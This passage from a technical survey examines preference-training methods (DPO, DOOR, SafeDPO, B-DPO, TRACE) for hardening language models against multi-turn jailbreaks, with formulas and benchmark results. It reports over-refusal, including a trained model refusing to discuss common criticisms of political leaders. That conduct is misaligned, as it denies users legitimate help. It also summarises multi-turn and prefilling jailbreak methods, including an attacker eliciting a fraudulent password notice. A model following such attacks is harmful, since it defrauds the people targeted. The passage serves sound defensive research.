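3. The preferred reply uses only what the target can know at that point. A rewrite by an author who has seen the attacker's goal might accuse the course instructor of planning a fraud at turn 3.
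4. A refusal that explains itself gives away no usable detail. In Zhang and colleagues' supervised test, specific refusals led to fewer actionable answers overall than fixed ones, but to slightly more highly specific ones, 5.2% against 4.0%.
5. The preferred reply's perplexity, measured without the safety instruction, is not among the highest in the dataset.
6. Length doesn't reveal the label across the dataset as a whole. Pairs with a long, helpful preferred reply can balance those with a short refusal, which avoids discarding every unequal pair.
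7. Style doesn't reveal the label either. If the replies have different authors, a classifier trained on those authors' answers to harmless messages should do little better than chance at picking out the preferred replies.
8. The developer records every prefix that yields no acceptable pair, together with its turn number. If most of them come from late turns, the dataset is missing the situations in which the target is weakest.

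## What DPO's loss does with a safe and a harmful reply

Training on a pair that passes every check can still have side effects, because DPO controls only how likely the safe reply is relative to the harmful one. How each reply's own probability changes depends on the replies' lengths, their similarity and the model parameters they share.

### The gradient and its weight

The gradient of a quantity lists its slopes with respect to all the model's parameters, and training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss. For a pair with margin $\Delta_\theta$, the slope of DPO's loss with respect to the margin is $-\sigma(-\Delta_\theta)$. The reference model is frozen, so the margin's gradient is $\beta$ times the difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities. The chain rule then gives

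$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta_\theta)\Bigl(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid h)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid h)\Bigr).$$

The bracket directs training towards the preferred reply and away from the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-\Delta_\theta)$ is a weight between 0 and 1, the same quantity as DPO's "push" in the comparison with MTSA's loss. It shrinks as the margin grows and is almost zero at a margin of 6.5. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weight, training can make the language model degenerate.

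The weight also has a drawback, because it is largest when the model's ordering disagrees with the label, even if the label is wrong. A mislabelled pair at a margin of −1.3 has a weight of 0.79, almost four times that of a correctly labelled pair at 1.3. If 10% of the pairs were mislabelled and all pairs had reached these margins, the mislabelled pairs would account for 29% of the total weight.

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, object that DPO gives pairs of unlikely replies the same weight as pairs of likely ones. The margin measures change since the start of training, so every pair begins with the same weight, whether the target almost always complies or almost always refuses after that pair's prefix.

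### How a safe reply becomes less likely

The first worked example had changes of +5 and −8 in log-probability. With $\beta=0.1$, changes of −3 and −16 give exactly the same margin and loss:

| Change for the safe reply | Change for the harmful reply | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 (about 150 times more likely) | −8 (about 3,000 times less likely) | 1.3 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| −3 (about 20 times less likely) | −16 (about 9 million times less likely) | 1.3 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

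In the second row, both replies have lost probability, so other replies must have gained it. Those could be refusals or fraudulent notices in different words, and DPO's loss is the same either way.

This can happen because the same parameters produce both replies. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small step of plain gradient descent on one pair changes them by approximately

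$$c\,\bigl(\lVert g^+\rVert^2-g^+\!\cdot g^-\bigr)\quad\text{and}\quad c\,\bigl(g^+\!\cdot g^--\lVert g^-\rVert^2\bigr),$$

where *c* is the learning rate times $\beta$ times the weight. The dot product $g^+\!\cdot g^-$ measures how far a step that raises one reply also raises the other. If it is larger than $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$, the safe reply becomes less likely. With $\lVert g^+\rVert^2=4$, $\lVert g^-\rVert^2=23$ and a dot product of 7, the safe reply changes by −3 units and the harmful one by −16, as in the second row of the table.

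### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a drop in the likelihood of preferred replies. They showed it by training the small model OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer the one-word answer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

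They then trained two chat models to refuse harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench test set. Each model wrote two replies per request, and a judge marked refusals as preferred over other replies. When both replies were refusals, or neither was, a reward model chose between them. After DPO, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the training requests dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts.

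The models wrote both replies themselves, which did best in the comparison of seven sources. But in more than 70% of the pairs, both replies were refusals. Training therefore lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another, and the lost probability moved to compliant answers. Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of two non-refusals.

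To find such pairs in advance, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's hidden embeddings, the internal vectors from which it predicts each next token. With $H^+$ and $H^-$ for the sums of these vectors over the tokens of the two replies, the score is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=H^+\!\cdot H^--\lVert H^+\rVert^2.$$

The score has the same form as the condition on the gradients, but computing it takes only one pass through the data. Among groups of 512 pairs from an ordinary preference dataset, groups with higher scores always had a larger drop in the likelihood of the preferred replies.

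In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Adding a supervised term that directly raises the preferred reply's likelihood also raised the refusal rate, but by less.

Likelihood displacement doesn't always make a model less safe. Cherednichenko and Klypa trained models from eight families on SafeRLHF pairs. They tracked likelihood on Gemma-2 and found that DPO clearly made the preferred replies less likely. Across all the models, DPO still greatly reduced harmful answers, but it increased over-refusal and lowered the quality of ordinary answers. One possible reason is that the lost probability went to other, blunter refusals, though they did not test this.

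Their own method, Suan, adds a term that holds each reply's likelihood near its starting value. It caused less over-refusal at nearly the same level of safety. The comparison favours Suan somewhat, because they chose its settings by experiment but used published defaults for the other methods.

### Separate training for refusal and unlearning

*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) argues from DPO's gradient that DPO suppresses harmful replies more than it strengthens refusals. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also cites earlier work that found this imbalance. In the calculation above, the harmful reply's log-probability falls by more than the safe reply's rises whenever $g^-$ is longer than $g^+$. The 2025 paper also reports that DPO lowered the probability of tokens in safe replies.

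They also object that DPO generalises poorly to contexts outside its training data. A pair at turn 4 trains the model to refuse directly after the attacker's message, but not to stop after writing the first two sentences of the fraudulent notice, because the refusal never appears in that position.

Their method, DOOR (dual-objective optimization for refusal), replaces the comparison with two separate objectives. For the first, the researchers place an opening *o* of the harmful reply before the refusal and train the model to refuse from there:

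$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{refuse}}=-\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid h,o).$$

The second is an unlearning objective, which lowers the harmful reply's likelihood compared with the reference model. A fall in the harmful reply's likelihood can no longer make up for a fall in the refusal's, because each reply has its own term.

The researchers report that DOOR improves resistance to multi-turn attacks and to attacks that begin the model's reply with harmful words. Their multi-turn test used fixed conversations, 94 for Llama and 68 for Gemma, in which the base model had written the earlier replies. A single conversation changes ASR by 1.1 points on Llama and 1.5 on Gemma, so small differences mean little.

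The test measures whether a model can refuse after another model has complied, which is similar to what DOOR trains. But a trained model might have refused at an earlier turn, and an attacker could then have changed approach, so the test can't show how the model would do in a live attack.

### SafeDPO's swaps and margin

SafeDPO keeps the comparison between replies but adds a safe or unsafe label to each one. As Cherednichenko and Klypa describe it, it swaps the replies if the preferred one is unsafe and the rejected one safe, and it discards the pair if both are unsafe. With *s* = 1 for an unsafe reply and *s* = 0 for a safe one, its loss after the swaps is

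$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SafeDPO}}=-\log\sigma\bigl(\Delta_\theta-(s^--s^+)\,\delta\bigr),$$

where $\delta$ is a positive constant. For a safe reply against an unsafe one, the weight becomes $\sigma(\delta-\Delta_\theta)$. If $\delta$ were 5, a pair at a margin of 1.3 would have a weight of 0.98 instead of 0.21. With $\beta=0.1$, the weight would not fall to 0.21 until the difference in log-probability reached 63, compared with 13 in DPO.

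In *BSO*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show that this loss follows from subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward of every unsafe reply. They note that the penalty changes a pair's weight but not the direction of the update. SafeDPO therefore gives more weight to an update that may already lower the safe reply's likelihood. This agrees with Cherednichenko and Klypa's results, in which SafeDPO also lowered the likelihood of preferred replies and increased over-refusal.

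Too large a penalty can be counterproductive. Nguyen and colleagues tested their own, related loss on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and found the best balance at a penalty of 30. At 40 and above, the share of harmless replies fell again.

SafeDPO's swap would help methods that choose the preferred reply by a combined safety and helpfulness score. For example, MTSA's reward can in principle rank a conversation with a fraudulent notice above one with a flat refusal, and a safety label would correct the order. SafeDPO changes nothing at latent-risk turns, because a judge would label both replies safe, so the method would neither swap them nor add a margin.

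### B-DPO and unequal learning

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* that one reply in a pair may be easier for a model to learn than the other. They estimate this difference from mutual information, which here means how much the user's message reduces the model's uncertainty about the reply's words. For harmful requests, the safe reply tended to have higher mutual information.

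One study split 20,000 SafeRLHF pairs into a half with small gaps in mutual information and a half with large gaps, and trained on each separately. Training on the large-gap half produced wider margins but slightly less safe models. For Mistral-7B, the difference was 1.28 percentage points on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, and 4 points on XSTest's unsafe prompts. Assuming the usual 313 requests in StrongReject and 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest, that is four replies on StrongReject and eight on XSTest. The result is weak evidence that unequal learning harms safety, but it is another reason not to judge training by its margins.

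Their remedy, B-DPO, multiplies each reply's term in the margin by its own weight:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{B}}=\lambda^+\rho_\theta(y^+\mid h)-\lambda^-\rho_\theta(y^-\mid h),\qquad \lambda^\pm=\frac{2\,(I^\mp)^{\alpha}}{(I^+)^{\alpha}+(I^-)^{\alpha}}.$$

$I^+$ and $I^-$ are the two mutual information values. $\alpha$ controls the strength of the correction, and Zhao and colleagues set it to 1.5. If $I^+=2$ and $I^-=1$, the safe reply gets a weight of 0.52 and the harmful one 1.48. Another factor rescales the loss to keep the overall strength of training the same as in DPO.

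On harmful requests, then, B-DPO usually trains more on suppressing the harmful reply, whereas DOOR gives refusal its own objective. With the gradients from the earlier example, B-DPO's weights would lower the safe reply by 8.3 units in one step instead of 3. The constant *Z(h)* also no longer cancels when the weights are unequal, so DPO's derivation doesn't justify B-DPO's loss.

The test results are nevertheless good. The table shows the percentage of safe replies to StrongReject and under PAIR, the attack that keeps rewording a request:

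| Training | Qwen2-7B, StrongReject | Qwen2-7B, PAIR | Mistral-7B, StrongReject | Mistral-7B, PAIR | Vicuna-7B, StrongReject | Vicuna-7B, PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 80.5 | 58 | 47.1 | 32 | 67.5 | 44 |
| DPO | 84.0 | 76 | 70.3 | 72 | 78.9 | 56 |
| SafeDPO | 86.5 | 68 | 72.2 | 78 | 80.5 | 52 |
| B-DPO | 92.0 | 80 | 73.5 | 80 | 85.6 | 58 |

B-DPO was the safest in every column. Its lead over DPO on the PAIR test was only one to four requests out of 50. The gains on StrongReject for Qwen2-7B and Vicuna-7B are more convincing.

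It is less clear that balancing the replies caused these gains. On Qwen2-7B, the two weights alone raised the StrongReject score only from 84.0% to 85.3%, the rescaling factor alone raised it to 86.6%, and combining the weights with the factor raised it to 92.0%. Zhao and colleagues did not test multi-turn attacks. They also used only XSTest's unsafe prompts, so their results don't show whether B-DPO increases over-refusal.

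### Replies of different lengths

A typical pair at a harmful turn has a short refusal and a long harmful reply. Suppose the refusal has 40 tokens and the fraudulent notice has 300. If training makes each token of the notice about 4% less likely and leaves the refusal unchanged, the log-probability of the notice falls by 13. The margin is then 1.3, and the pair has less than half its initial weight. Yet the model may be almost as likely as before to write a notice in slightly different words.

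A longer rejected reply may also make likelihood displacement worse. In ordinary preference data, Razin and colleagues found that the rejected reply was often longer in pairs with high similarity scores, while the preferred reply tended to be longer in pairs with low scores. They did not test length separately from content, so the effect of length alone is an inference. A refusal and a fraudulent notice, though, differ greatly in content, which should lower the score. In the refusal experiment, pairs of one refusal and one compliant answer tended to score lower than pairs with two replies of the same type.

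Suan's weighting could have the opposite problem with long replies. It depends on the current probabilities of the two replies, and any particular 300-token notice is very improbable. If the notice has a log-probability of −200 and the refusal −40, the pair counts as already correct and gets almost no weight. The model might still comply nearly every time, with the probability spread over a vast number of versions of the notice. Cherednichenko and Klypa's good results suggest that this wasn't a serious problem for SafeRLHF pairs, but the gap in log-probability could be larger for pairs from long attacks.

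### Replies with the same opening

When both replies start with the same words *o*, each log-probability contains the term $\log\pi_\theta(o\mid h)$, which cancels in DPO's margin. The shared opening therefore acts as part of the prefix, and the loss does not directly raise or lower its probability. The cancellation follows exactly from the formula, but its effects on a trained model are inferred.

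Suppose both replies at turn 4 of the password conversation begin by offering to help with a message to staff. DPO would train what comes after the offer and leave the compliant opening as likely as before, except for side effects. If the opening largely decides how a reply continues, as Ma, Liu and colleagues argue, the pair fails to train the most important tokens. The two replies in a pair at a harmful turn should normally differ from the first few words onward.

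A shared opening can also be useful. If both replies begin with the first two sentences of the notice, and the preferred one then breaks off and refuses, the pair trains the model to recover partway through a harmful reply. This resembles DOOR's refusal training. Because the shared opening cancels in DPO's margin, the loss would not reward the harmful sentences. B-DPO would lack this advantage, because its unequal weights leave part of the opening in the margin. None of these studies tested such pairs in conversations.

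### Latent-risk pairs that differ by a few sentences

At turn 3, a careful editor might keep most of the target's answer, remove two sentences about what makes a notice convincing and add a warning. The resulting pair may be risky for DPO, even though it seems ideal because the replies differ only in what matters. The gradients of the two replies' log-probabilities are nearly the same, so a training step mostly shifts both log-probabilities together and widens the margin only slightly.

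Suppose $\lVert g^+\rVert^2=100$, $\lVert g^-\rVert^2=110$ and the dot product is 103. One step lowers the log-probability of the preferred reply by 3 units and that of the rejected reply by 7. At that rate, the preferred reply would lose almost 10 by the time the margin reached 1.3, compared with 3 in the earlier example. The lost probability might go to a blunt refusal, which would hurt the course instructor, or to an even more detailed list.

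The evidence on small edits is mixed. *New Desiderata* cites an observation that DPO can become less accurate when the replies differ by only a few edits. Razin and colleagues found that the number of edits did not predict likelihood displacement, but their own score did. Their refusal experiment supports the concern about similar replies more directly, since pairs with two replies of the same type lowered refusal rates even though training aimed only at safety. But the experiment used single messages, and the two replies were separate samples rather than edited versions of one answer.

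Filtering by similarity is a poor solution here. A latent-risk pair normally consists of two non-refusals, and pairs of this type tended to score high on similarity in Razin et al.'s experiment. A strict filter could therefore remove most of the latent-risk pairs and leave only pairs at harmful turns. The supervised term on the preferred reply looks more suitable because it keeps the pair and raises the likelihood of that reply, which training might otherwise lower. Another option is to give more weight to the tokens that differ, as Li et al.'s TRACE does for single-turn pairs. The benefit of either option for latent-risk pairs is an inference, which a developer could check by measuring the preferred reply's likelihood before and after training and by reading new answers to the same prefixes.

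### Pairs that reject refusals

To reduce over-refusal, a developer might add harmless requests with a helpful answer as the preferred reply and a refusal as the rejected one. Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) found in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* that even a few such pairs can weaken a model's safety on harmful requests. A developer who adds them should therefore repeat the harmful-request and multi-turn tests as well as the over-refusal tests. Using a vague or incomplete answer as the rejected reply, where it need not be a refusal, would avoid training directly against refusing, but none of the studies here tested this.

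## Single-turn pairs tested on multi-turn attacks

Building pairs from multi-turn attacks takes an attacker, a target and a judge, and the labels on early turns are uncertain. Developers could avoid this if single-turn pairs also protected a model in long conversations. Ordinary DPO on such pairs gives little reason to expect that, but Li et al.'s TRACE, published in October 2026, is the strongest evidence so far against needing multi-turn data. It roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks with only 400 single-turn pairs.

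### Earlier methods barely transferred

Single-turn training did little against multi-turn attacks in the DOOR experiments. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* also describes W-DOOR, a version that gives extra weight to words such as "cannot" that mark the change to a refusal. On the fixed multi-turn conversations, DPO left Llama-3-8B's ASR unchanged at 52.1%, while DOOR lowered it to 48.9% and W-DOOR to 44.7%. W-DOOR did far better against attacks that begin the model's reply with harmful words, cutting the ASR from 54.7% to 3.4%.

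The researchers suggest that the multi-turn results were weak because the training data contained no long conversations. However, the training method may matter as much as the number of turns in the data. A published model hardened with circuit breakers had an ASR of only 21.3% on the same conversations, and Ren and colleagues also got a large reduction from circuit breakers with single-turn data.

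### Crediting the first word of a refusal

Li et al.'s TRACE trains on ordinary preference pairs but does not use DPO's margin. As in DOOR, one term in its loss raises the probability of the preferred reply, and a separate term lowers the probability of parts of the rejected one.

To decide which words of a refusal matter most, Li and colleagues compare two frozen models. One is the reference model. The other is a public copy of it from which someone has removed the internal direction that produces refusals. For the *j*-th token of the preferred reply, the contrast between them is

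$$r_j=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j^+\mid x,y_{<j}^+)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{abl}}(y_j^+\mid x,y_{<j}^+),$$

where *x* is the request and $\pi_{\mathrm{abl}}$ is the copy that rarely refuses. A large contrast means that the token is typical of refusing. Each token then also gets credit for the tokens that follow it, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step:

$$G_j=r_j+\gamma\,G_{j+1}.$$

If the refusal is "I cannot help" and its tokens have contrasts of 1.0, 1.5 and 0, a method that weights each token separately, as W-DOOR does, would give "cannot" the most weight. With $\gamma=0.5$, the credits are 1.75, 1.5 and 0, so "I" gets the most. This makes sense if the opening of a reply determines how it continues, as Ma, Liu and colleagues argue.

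The method converts the credits into weights $w_j$ that average 1 over the reply, and uses them in a supervised loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{+}=-\sum_j w_j\log\pi_\theta(y_j^+\mid x,y_{<j}^+).$$

The weighting accounts for most of TRACE's effect. On Llama-3.1-8B, the full method had a mean ASR of 27.1% over seven multi-turn attacks, and removing the weighting raised this to 50.4%. Adding the weighting to ordinary DPO lowered its mean ASR from 58.9% to 41.3% and lengthened training from 1.53 to 1.56 hours. The weighting doesn't require single-turn data, so a developer could also try it on multi-turn pairs.

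### Suppressing parts of the harmful reply

Lowering the probability of every word in a harmful reply would also penalise its harmless text. TRACE therefore selects up to ten tokens in the rejected reply, choosing those whose probability under the model is highest relative to the reference model. These are the tokens that training has suppressed least or made more likely, and they aren't necessarily harmful.

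Lowering one word's probability could simply raise a synonym's. At each selected position, TRACE therefore builds a target distribution to train against. It puts half the weight on the actual token and spreads the other half over that token and the model's ten most probable tokens at that point, in proportion to their current probabilities.

Whether this suppresses the alternatives depends on how confident the model is. Li and colleagues show that a direct training step lowers an alternative's score only if the shortlist has less than half of the total probability. If the shortlist has 90% and one alternative has 30%, that alternative's share of the target is 0.5 × 0.3/0.9, or about 17%. Because this is below 30%, the step raises the alternative's score. Language models often give their top ten tokens more than half of the probability, so this part may often do the opposite of what its designers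 intended. It still helps overall, since removing it raised the mean ASR from 27.1% to 34.9%, but the reason is unclear.

A third part penalises large gradients, which limits how far training moves the model. It replaces the ordinary helpful examples that many other methods mix in.

### Five models and seven attacks

Li and colleagues tested five open models with between 1 and 27 billion parameters. Two of the attacks replay fixed user messages. In the other five, including Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming, an attacker model responds to the target's replies. TRACE had the lowest ASR in all 35 combinations of model and attack. The table shows the mean over the seven attacks for each model, in per cent, calculated from the published results:

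| Model | Original | DPO | W-DOOR | TRACE (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 62.3 | 59.0 | 53.1 | 26.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9 | 58.9 | 59.3 | 27.1 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 56.4 | 55.0 | 49.9 | 27.3 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 59.9 | 55.6 | 42.8 | 29.5 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 47.1 | 58.3 | 59.0 | 34.4 |
| Mean | 57.1 | 57.4 | 52.8 | 29.0 |

Li and colleagues write that TRACE lowers the mean ASR from 52.81% to 28.98% compared with previous methods. The 52.81% is W-DOOR's mean, not the mean for the untrained models or for all earlier methods combined. Choosing the best competing method for each model gives a mean of 51.88%, so the reduction is nearly the same with either comparison.

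None of the rival methods used multi-turn training data. One of them, X-Boundary, normally uses conversations from SafeMTData, but here it received the same 400 single-turn pairs as the others. The experiment therefore shows that a better loss makes single-turn pairs much more effective, but not that they are as good as multi-turn pairs. Results from other papers don't settle that comparison either. On Llama-3.1-8B, SafeMTData cut ActorAttack's success rate from 44.0% to 8.9% in Rahman and colleagues' tests, and TRACE cut it from 58.2% to 22.1%, but the attack settings and judges differed.

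Ordinary DPO on the same pairs left the mean ASR unchanged. For a developer who wants to keep DPO's loss, this is evidence for using multi-turn pairs, or at least against relying on a few hundred single-turn ones.

Some of the published numbers are probably copying errors. The original Qwen-3.5-27B has exactly the same ASR as the original Llama-3.1-8B on all seven attacks, and W-DOOR's results on Qwen-3.6-27B match those on Llama-3.1-8B for six of the seven. Separate tests are unlikely to agree this closely. Without those three models, the mean ASR is 51.5% for W-DOOR and 26.9% for TRACE, so the main result still holds. The version of W-DOOR tested on the two 27-billion-parameter models was also a reduced one, with equal token weights and no helpful data.

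Li and colleagues chose TRACE's settings for Llama-3.1-8B on the same benchmarks they used for the final test. The choice made a large difference, since the mean ASR was 27.1% with a discount of 0.5 but 43.6% with 0 and 40.3% with 0.9. They used similar settings for the other four models and got similar gains, so tuning on the test can't explain the whole effect. They report averages over five runs but used a single training seed, so we don't know how much the results vary between seeds.

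### What happened to helpfulness

No model lost more than 1.23 points on MMLU or on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a text. Both tests compare the probabilities of given answers and never have the model write a reply, so they can't detect whether it has become curt or evasive.

The over-refusal results are less favourable to TRACE. Llama-3.1-8B refused 5.5% of XSTest's safe prompts before training, 10.2% after DPO and 17.2% after TRACE. A smaller setting for the gradient penalty reduced the refusal rate to 12.2% with a mean ASR of 31.3%, which is a good trade-off. The largest setting lowered the ASR to 23.6%, but the model refused 47.5% of the safe prompts. Li and colleagues measured over-refusal only on this model.

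In one of their published conversations, for example, the user asks about common criticisms of political leaders, then asks which of those criticisms people most often make of the current president. The model answers that it can't help with "illegal or harmful activities, including criticisms of political leaders". The preferred replies in the training data may have encouraged such answers. The 400 pairs contain only 222 different refusals, with a median length of 14 words.

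### Why a low loss guarantees nothing

Li and colleagues also ask what training on single prompts can guarantee about a conversation. Without further assumptions, it guarantees nothing. Two models that behave identically on every training prompt have the same loss. If an attacker opens with a message longer than any training prompt, the history at every turn is also longer, so it never matches a training prompt. One model could therefore be safe at every turn of this conversation and the other harmful at every turn, despite having the same loss.

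The same proof applies to multi-turn pairs, because any dataset contains finitely many histories and an attacker can always produce a new one. Both kinds of data rely on the model generalising from the contexts it has seen, so it is more useful to ask which contexts make this easier.

A wide margin doesn't guarantee safety even on a training prompt, because training can widen the margin by making only the first word of the harmful reply less likely.

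### A bound with four conditions

To say when training does carry over, Li and colleagues follow the probability that the model's next token is an unsafe one. Let $q_0(c)$ be this probability for the original model at a point *c* in a reply, and $q(c)$ the same for the trained model. Adding up $q_0(c)$ over all the points that an attack on the trained model reaches gives an expected total *B*, the risk budget. Four quantities then determine how much of the budget training removes:

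- Coverage *k* is the share of the budget at points that have a counterpart in the training data, meaning a rejected reply to a request with the same harmful intent, on which training has worked.
- Suppression *s* measures how well it worked there. At the counterpart $\bar c$, the unsafe probability has fallen to at most $e^{-s}$ of its original value.
- Transfer slack $\varepsilon$ allows for differences between the attack and its counterpart. The unsafe probability may differ by a factor of up to $e^{\varepsilon}$, once for the trained model and once for the original.
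- Leakage $\ell$ is the total increase in unsafe probability at points without coverage.

In the password conversation, *c* could be the start of the model's reply at turn 4, and $\bar c$ the start of its reply to a direct request for a fraudulent e-mail. At each covered point, three steps connect the trained model's risk to the original's:

$$q(c)\le e^{\varepsilon}q(\bar c)\le e^{\varepsilon-s}q_0(\bar c)\le e^{2\varepsilon-s}q_0(c).$$

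The first step moves from the attack to the training example, the second uses the suppression achieved there, and the third moves back. At points without coverage, the risk stays at most what it was, plus the leakage. Adding everything up gives a limit on *N*, the expected number of harmful replies in the conversation:

$$N\le\bigl[1-k\,(1-e^{2\varepsilon-s})\bigr]B+\ell.$$

Suppose coverage is 0.8, suppression 2, slack 0.3 and leakage zero. Then $e^{0.6-2}$ is about 0.25, so the covered 80% of the budget shrinks to about 20%. The other 20% is unchanged, so the total is about 40% of *B*. Even perfect suppression would leave the uncovered 20%. If the slack were 1, it would cancel the suppression because it counts twice in the exponent, and the bound would stay at *B*.

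The bound is conditional, and Li and colleagues did not estimate coverage, slack or leakage for any model. Their loss also doesn't guarantee the required suppression. A smaller budget doesn't prove that the trained model is safer than the original, because *B* describes the original model in conversations that the trained model reached, and the original may have had different ones. The budget is also a sum over many tokens, so it can be large. If *B* were 5, reducing it to 40% would still allow two harmful replies per conversation, so the bound would not usefully limit the ASR.

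The bound can also underestimate how much suppression carries over. Suppose an innocent-looking history makes the model 100 times more likely to comply, both before and after training. Suppression then carries over in full, because the history affects both models equally. But $\varepsilon$ would have to be at least 4.6 to allow for the factor of 100, so the bound would guarantee some suppression only if *s* exceeded 9.2.

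The theory concerns single-turn training, but its steps would work just as well with training examples taken from conversations, so it also shows what multi-turn pairs might add. A pair at turn 4 resembles a real attack more closely than a direct request does, which should reduce the slack. Whether such pairs raise coverage depends on how many different goals and histories the dataset contains.

### Many turns or many tries?

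Another objection to multi-turn data is that each extra turn gives the attacker another chance to get a harmful reply. A ten-turn attack with an ASR of 40% is no stronger than ten independent requests that each succeed 5% of the time. Li and colleagues cite *Multi-turn jailbreaks are simpler than they seem* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) for the claim that varying a single-turn attack recovers much of the multi-turn advantage.

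Scoring rules can build this advantage into the results. Li and colleagues count an attack as successful if any reply in the conversation is harmful. *SEMA-Auto* (2026), a paper on automated attacks, compares this to giving a single-turn attacker as many attempts as there are turns. The effect is largest for X-Teaming, which typically collected 70 replies from the target for each goal. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of being harmful, 70 replies would give an ASR of about 50%. TRACE's mean ASR under X-Teaming was 54.0%, its highest for any attack.

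Judging errors accumulate in the same way. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the target declines to help with a threatening letter, and the judge describes the refusal but records a successful attack. If such errors occurred independently in 1% of safe replies, a model that always replied safely would also have about a 50% chance of being marked as failing at least once in 70 replies.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains why success over one attempt and success over several are different quantities. The paper likens comparing them to judging one medical treatment by two-year survival and another by three-year survival. Nor can a single-attempt rate simply be converted into a ten-attempt rate. An average of 10% could mean that one goal in ten always succeeds, so ten attempts still give 10%, or that every goal succeeds 10% of the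 time, so ten attempts give 65%.

Extra attempts can't explain everything, though. In the swear-word experiment, when Russinovich and colleagues removed the opening message but kept the last one the same, a single reply was far less likely to comply. RED QUEEN also scores only one reply per attack. Its cover story worked better over three turns than in a single message on GPT-4o, but worse on Llama3-8B.

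The number of attempts also matters more for some attacks than for others. *MT-JailBench* (2026) compared attack methods under a common limit of three retries per turn, ten interactions in total and no restarts. Some methods depended heavily on higher limits, while Crescendo's performance was comparatively stable.

An average can also hide which technique benefits from more turns. *APort Vault* (2026) tests whether attackers can get AI agents to make payments they should not make. Across seven types of attack, 10 of 38,204 single-turn attempts and 130 of 36,436 multi-turn attempts succeeded. But 112 of the 130 multi-turn successes came from one technique, forged receipts. For the other six types combined, 9 of 36,020 single-turn attempts and 18 of 34,253 multi-turn attempts succeeded. The researchers warn against generalising from one domain, and measured completed payments rather than harmful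 replies.

The two explanations call for different training data. To the extent that attacks succeed through repeated attempts, developers should lower the chance of failure on each attempt, which varied single-turn pairs can do. Where the conversation history itself changes the model's answer, the training data should include such histories.

### Comparing the two kinds of data

The main advantage of multi-turn pairs is that they train the model on contexts that single-turn pairs leave out. For example, the endpoint pairs that Yan and colleagues build include the full dialogue before the harmful question. Latent-risk pairs also require multi-turn data, since the turn 3 question in the password conversation gives no sign of risk by itself. So far, however, the measured benefit of latent-risk pairs is small.

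Single-turn pairs are much easier to collect than multi-turn pairs. A developer needs a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer, and public datasets contain plenty of each. He et al. ran attacks on 5,000 goals to get roughly 7,000 multi-turn pairs. Training with TRACE offsets some of the effort saved on collection, because it needs two frozen scoring models and took 2.98 hours on Llama-3.1-8B, almost twice as long as DPO.

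Multi-turn pairs also take longer to process. Suppose each user message has 50 tokens, each ordinary reply has 300, the fraudulent notice has 300, and a refusal has 40. The prefix at turn 4 then has 1,100 tokens. DPO normally processes the prefix once with each reply, so the pair takes 2,540 tokens, compared with 440 for a pair that answers a single message, though both pairs train the model on the same 340 reply tokens.

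Labels are more reliable in single-turn data because the request states the harmful aim. A judge doesn't have to predict what a harmless-looking answer will lead to, as it does in the early turns of a multi-turn attack. Mistakes still occur. In Li and colleagues' data, 21 of the 400 rejected replies were empty, so they contained no harmful text to suppress.

Single-turn pairs are also less tied to known attacks. SafeMTData and XGuard-Train each protected best against the attack used to produce them, whereas direct requests aren't based on any conversational strategy. TRACE's gains across seven attacks are consistent with this, but they came from its loss function, since DPO on the same pairs didn't produce such broad gains.

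Both single-turn and multi-turn data can cause over-refusal. He et al. note that supervised training on multi-turn safety data usually requires careful mixing with helpful data to avoid it. TRACE tripled false refusals without any multi-turn data. A model trained on direct requests may refuse harmless messages that contain alarming words, while one trained on long attacks may refuse a harmless subject or series of related questions. XSTest can detect only the first problem because it consists of single messages.

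Comparing the models after one pass through the data could also give a different result from comparing them after ten. In the DOOR experiments, most of the resistance to harmful openings came in the first of ten passes, while over-refusal often fell with further training.

### A fair comparison

To isolate the effect of the data, both versions should start from the same model, use the same harmful goals and the same sources for the preferred and rejected replies, and process the same number of tokens. At the lengths above, one million tokens covers about 390 multi-turn pairs or 2,270 single-turn pairs. The single-turn version could then have five or six pairs per goal, each with a differently worded request. This would also test Yang and colleagues' objection, because the single-turn data would contain the kind of variation they say accounts for much of the multi-turn advantage.

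With equal token budgets, the multi-turn dataset has far fewer pairs, so a second run should match the number of pairs instead. Each dataset should be used to train two models, one with DPO and one with the loss from Li et al.'s TRACE. If multi-turn pairs helped with DPO but not with the TRACE loss, a better loss could replace them. Evaluating every model after each epoch would show whether the ranking depends on when training stops.

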